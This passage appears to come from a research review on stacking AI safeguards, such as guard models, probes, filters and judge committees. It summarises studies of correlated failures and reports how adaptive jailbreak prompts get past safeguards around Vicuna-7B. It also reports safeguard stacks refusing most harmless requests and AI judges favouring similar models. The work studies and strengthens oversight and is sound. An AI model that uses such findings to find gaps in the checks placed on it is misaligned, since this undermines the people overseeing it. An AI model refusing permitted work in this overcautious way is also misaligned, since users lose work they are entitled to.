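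Three models reviewed 1,215 of these requests, 767 lawful and 448 forbidden. Two were general-purpose models from Alibaba, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. The third was GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI guard model that applies whatever policy the operator supplies. Jing and colleagues combined the saved decisions, approving a request only if every reviewer in the set had approved it.

| Reviewers | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Lawful requests blocked (of 767) |
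|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 111 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 | 179 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 119 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS Safeguard | 11 | 264 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 181 |
| All three | 0 | 265 |

Qwen3.5-27B was the best single reviewer. Its only wrong approval let a user named Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it, although owning a document gives no right to its folder. Adding GPT-OSS Safeguard removed that error but also blocked 171 more permitted requests. GPT-OSS Safeguard's mistakes included stopping Diana from viewing an expense she had submitted, even though the policy treats submitters as editors and editors as viewers.

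In this test, the second reviewer is worth adding only if a wrong approval does more than 171 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked request. That ratio depends on the share of requests that are forbidden, which was more than a third in this test. If only 1% were forbidden and the error rates stayed the same, the required ratio would be about 9,900. The benefit also came from a single request, so a second test could easily show none.

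An operator who has Qwen3.5-27B gains nothing from also running the weaker Qwen3.5-9B. Adding the 27B model to the 9B model removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and blocked only eight more lawful requests. But the 27B model alone makes the same one wrong approval and blocks 109 fewer lawful requests than the pair.

Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS Safeguard both approved 11 forbidden requests, compared with the seven expected if their errors were independent. They both blocked 26 lawful requests, the number expected under independence. This combination is unfavorable under "block if any blocks" because the shared misses reduce the benefit of adding the second reviewer, while its false blocks fall mostly on requests that the first would have allowed.

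### Unreadable output that looks like a denial

A cautious system carries out an action only if the guard clearly approves it. If the guard's output is unreadable, the system blocks the action, and a count of blocked actions will include it as if the guard had denied it.

Jing and colleagues show that counting blocked operations can be misleading. They used 160 cases written in ordinary language, half of them lawful. The cases come in groups that describe the same operation with different evidence of permission. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active, but not after the manager has withdrawn it. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B had to return its decision in a structured format, together with the requirements it had checked and its evidence. The system carried out none of the 80 forbidden operations, but the model had denied only 22 of them. The other 58 were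 blocked because the model's output broke the format's rules and the program couldn't read it. The same problem blocked 67 of the 80 lawful operations.

When the researchers forced the output to follow the format, every decision became readable. The system carried out 71 lawful operations, up from 10, and still carried out no forbidden ones. But in three further runs with more randomness, it carried out one, one and two forbidden operations with the format problem, and six, zero and three without it. Fixing a formatting bug can therefore expose misses that the bug was hiding.

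Changing the format can also change the model's judgment. The model allowed 13 more lawful operations when forced to use the structured format than when asked for a bare decision, but it blocked two that it had allowed under the simpler prompt. One was a $75 refund by an employee authorized to refund up to $100.

### Three meanings of failing together

The access requests in AuthorizationPairs did not try to deceive the reviewers. Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive test prompts to study seven safeguards around a chatbot called Vicuna-7B. The prompts expressed 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The safeguards were:

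- two filters that flag unusual text
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- two probes, small classifiers that read the chatbot's internal activity at different depths
- a system prompt that encourages the chatbot to refuse harmful requests
- a wrapper that gives the chatbot several slightly altered copies of a prompt and returns an answer from the majority

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that people often treat as one:

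1. Do the same harmful requests get past each safeguard, if the wording can adapt to each one separately?
2. Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt, word for word? The formula for joint failures given at the start applies only to this question.
3. How many requests get through the assembled stack, if the wording can adapt to the whole stack?

Suppose one wording of a request gets past safeguard A but not B, and another gets past B but not A. A count of requests that defeat both safeguards would include this one, even though neither wording gets past both. The request gets through a stack of A and B only if some other wording gets past both.

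### A baseline with no safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests got past each safeguard and calculated phi for every pair. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. On its own, this would suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

The researchers then ran the same test three times with no safeguard. The results varied between runs, but phi between two runs averaged 0.620. Without safeguards, this correlation must have come from something else, such as the choice of requests. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026, but the three baseline values themselves ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so no pair measurably exceeded it. The six pairs that included the guard model had a phi of 0.11 or less, but this is little evidence about diversity, because the guard model let only 3% of the requests through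 and there were hardly any failures to correlate.

Much of the correlation arose because some requests produced a harmful answer in nearly every run and others almost never did. Controlling for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard reduced the average phi among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. This is the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, with harmful requests in place of program inputs. It was weaker on a second chatbot, Llama-2-7B, where the same correction reduced phi by 34%. The baseline there ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too unstable for comparing pairs.

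The baseline helps explain why safeguards fail together, but two safeguards that fail on the same requests are a weak pair whatever the cause. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy. If the chatbot answers certain requests too readily, training it to refuse them may help more than replacing one safeguard with another kind.

### When a perfect correlation means that nothing happened

For the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts. One of the text filters and one of the probes blocked none of them, so the chatbot answered as it would have with no safeguard. The two therefore had a phi of exactly 1 with each other, as if they shared every weakness. The researchers noticed that neither had blocked anything because they had also run the prompts with no safeguard, and each of the two had a phi of 1 with that run as well.

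A safeguard can also block many prompts without providing much protection. On Llama-2-7B, the other probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its results correlated closely with those of the unprotected chatbot (phi = 0.965) because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

### The assembled stack

A team that has tested each safeguard separately might predict the stack's performance by counting the requests that got past all of them. The next table compares this prediction with the assembled stack's measured performance on Vicuna-7B. The first row shows the product of the safeguards' separate failure rates, which assumes that they fail independently.

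| Harmful requests that got through | Six safeguards, no guard model | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by independence | about 14% | about 0.4% |
| Got past every member separately | 47% | 1.7% |
| Got through the assembled stack | 57% | 2.3% |
| Got past the best single member | 65% | 3.0% |

The six-member stack let through ten percentage points more than the separate tests predicted. Four two-safeguard stacks let through about seven to nine points more than predicted, and none let through less than its better member did alone. For all seven safeguards, the difference was too small to measure.

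Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions, because some safeguards alter a prompt before it reaches the others. Chance could produce similar gaps, because the method counts a request toward the prediction only if it succeeds in every separate run, and results vary from run to run. With no safeguard, about 74% of requests succeeded in a run. With a phi of 0.62 between runs, only about 67% would succeed in both of two runs. The method would therefore predict 67% for a stack of two safeguards that do nothing, when the true figure is 74%. That error is about as large as the gaps for the pairs, so those gaps are weak evidence of interaction. They are still a good reason to test the assembled stack, because the prediction is too optimistic whatever the cause.

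The evidence of interaction is stronger for false refusals. With no safeguard, Vicuna-7B refused eight of 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. When each safeguard ran separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 prompts, so the stack was predicted to refuse 60. It refused 83, including 23 that the chatbot had not refused with any single safeguard. The result was identical in all three runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The system prompt and the voting wrapper both change what the chatbot receives, and together they can apparently cause refusals that neither causes alone. The stack also refused 398 of 400 prompts from a benchmark of harmless requests that chatbots tend to refuse.

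The guard model on its own let through 3% of the harmful requests and caused 26% of the harmless ones to be refused. Adding the other six safeguards raised false refusals to 83% without measurably reducing misses. However, the guard model let through 19% of the requests when Alotaibi and Ahmed used a second kind of adaptive prompt, so another safeguard would have had more to catch in that test.

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B date from 2023 and are small by current standards. Llama-2-7B is also so cautious that it refused half of the 100 harmless prompts with no safeguard, and it refused all of them with the full stack. The rates are therefore a poor guide to a current product. The two checks, testing without safeguards and testing the whole stack, still apply to any chatbot.

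### Committees of different models

A majority vote also depends on the voters making different mistakes. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three different models make a better committee than three copies of one. It formed all 20 possible committees of three from six small models from different families, and compared them with a committee of three copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every committee judged five chatbots' answers to 5,000 prompts. A much larger Qwen model supplied the reference labels.

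The figures for mixed committees in this table are medians over the 20 combinations.

| Chatbot whose answers they judged | Harmful answers caught, mixed | Harmful answers caught, copies | False alarms, mixed | False alarms, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
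| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues emphasize the two GLM chatbots, where the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful was higher with mixed committees, rising from 43.6% to 52.5% for GLM-4-9B and from 23.6% to 28.7% for GLM-4-32B. But in every comparison, the kind of committee that caught more harmful answers also raised more false alarms, so mixing models did not clearly reduce both errors. The median F1 score was higher for mixed committees on only two of the five chatbots, and on one of those by just 0.2 points.

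The comparison also used copies of only one model, Llama 3.1, so it can't separate the benefit of diversity from the effect of choosing that model. Three copies of a stricter model might have caught more harmful answers than the mixed committees did.

One case shows how diversity can help. A chatbot wrote a story in which a group of girls humiliates a boy, and the reference judge labelled it harmful. Three copies of Llama 3.1 all called it safe. In a mixed committee, Llama 3.1 made the same mistake, but Qwen3-8B and a Gemma model outvoted it.

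The more judges flagged an answer, the more likely it was to be harmful, and the sharpest rise came between one flag and two. An operator could allow answers that no judge flagged, send split decisions to a stronger model or a person, and block only answers that every judge flagged. Chen and colleagues recommend their system for this kind of sorting but say it is not a complete guardrail.

Two choices in the study affect its error rates. The researchers counted unreadable output as "safe", whereas Jing and colleagues' system blocked the action, so a malfunctioning judge would look lenient in one study and strict in the other. A Qwen model produced the reference labels, and another Qwen model was in the pool of judges. An outside model agreed with the reference labels on 99 of 100 sampled answers, but only eight or nine of the sampled answers were harmful, so the check is weak evidence of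 how well the reference judge recognizes harm.

### Errors that language models share

Mixing models can help only as far as the models differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second question set, where most questions had ten options, the paper compared 349 models. Pairs of models matched 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choices.

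Models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture matched more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they shared neither a developer nor an architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. Two products can be near-duplicates without their customers knowing, like the antivirus engines whose verdicts moved together.

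These percentages don't carry over to guard models, since two guards that are both wrong about an input always give the same wrong answer. Some wrong options in a quiz are also more tempting than others, so models choose the same one more often even without a common origin. The study therefore suggests that language models often go wrong for similar reasons, but it doesn't show how often two guards would miss the same input.

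In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are, using a method that could apply to guards. In its simplest form, for yes/no questions, the measure is Cohen's kappa calculated on whether each model was right. They sorted 130 models by accuracy, compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They warn that this could weaken panels of AI judges as the judges improve.

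Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why better models resemble one another more than weaker ones do. Alotaibi and Ahmed attributed most of the correlation on Vicuna-7B to difficulty, but they were studying why safeguards around one chatbot fail on the same requests, so the two findings are compatible.

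Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on a version of the test with known answers. A judge that shares a guard's blind spots may likewise overrate the guard, which is a reason for caution about the Qwen labels in *HeteroGuard*.

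*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven open models (three from Google's Gemma family, two Llama and two Qwen) responded to harmful requests, which neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues did. Each model answered the same 6,000 prompts, about half of which the source datasets had labelled malicious. An AI judge decided whether each answer was harmful. On a sample, it agreed with one human annotator 95% of the time and with another 93% of the time. The predictions in the next table are calculated from the models' published failure rates, which ranged from 1.5% to 6.2%.

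| Models that gave a harmful answer | Prompts observed | Prompts predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 509 | about 1,370 |
| Exactly one | 159 | about 1,230 |
| All three Gemma models and no others | 43 | about 0.9 |
| All seven | 18 | far below 1 |

The failures were concentrated on far fewer prompts than if the models had failed independently, partly because a harmless prompt rarely leads to a harmful answer from any model. But this can't explain the 43 prompts on which only the Gemma models failed. Even if every failure had come from the prompts labelled malicious, we would expect about three such cases if the models failed independently. Mishra and colleagues point out that models in one family share training data and methods.

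These were chatbots answering prompts, and a guard model built on Gemma might not inherit the same weaknesses. If it did, a second Gemma guard would not have helped with those 43 prompts, while all four Llama and Qwen models handled them safely. Choosing a different family would not have helped with the 18 prompts that all seven models failed.
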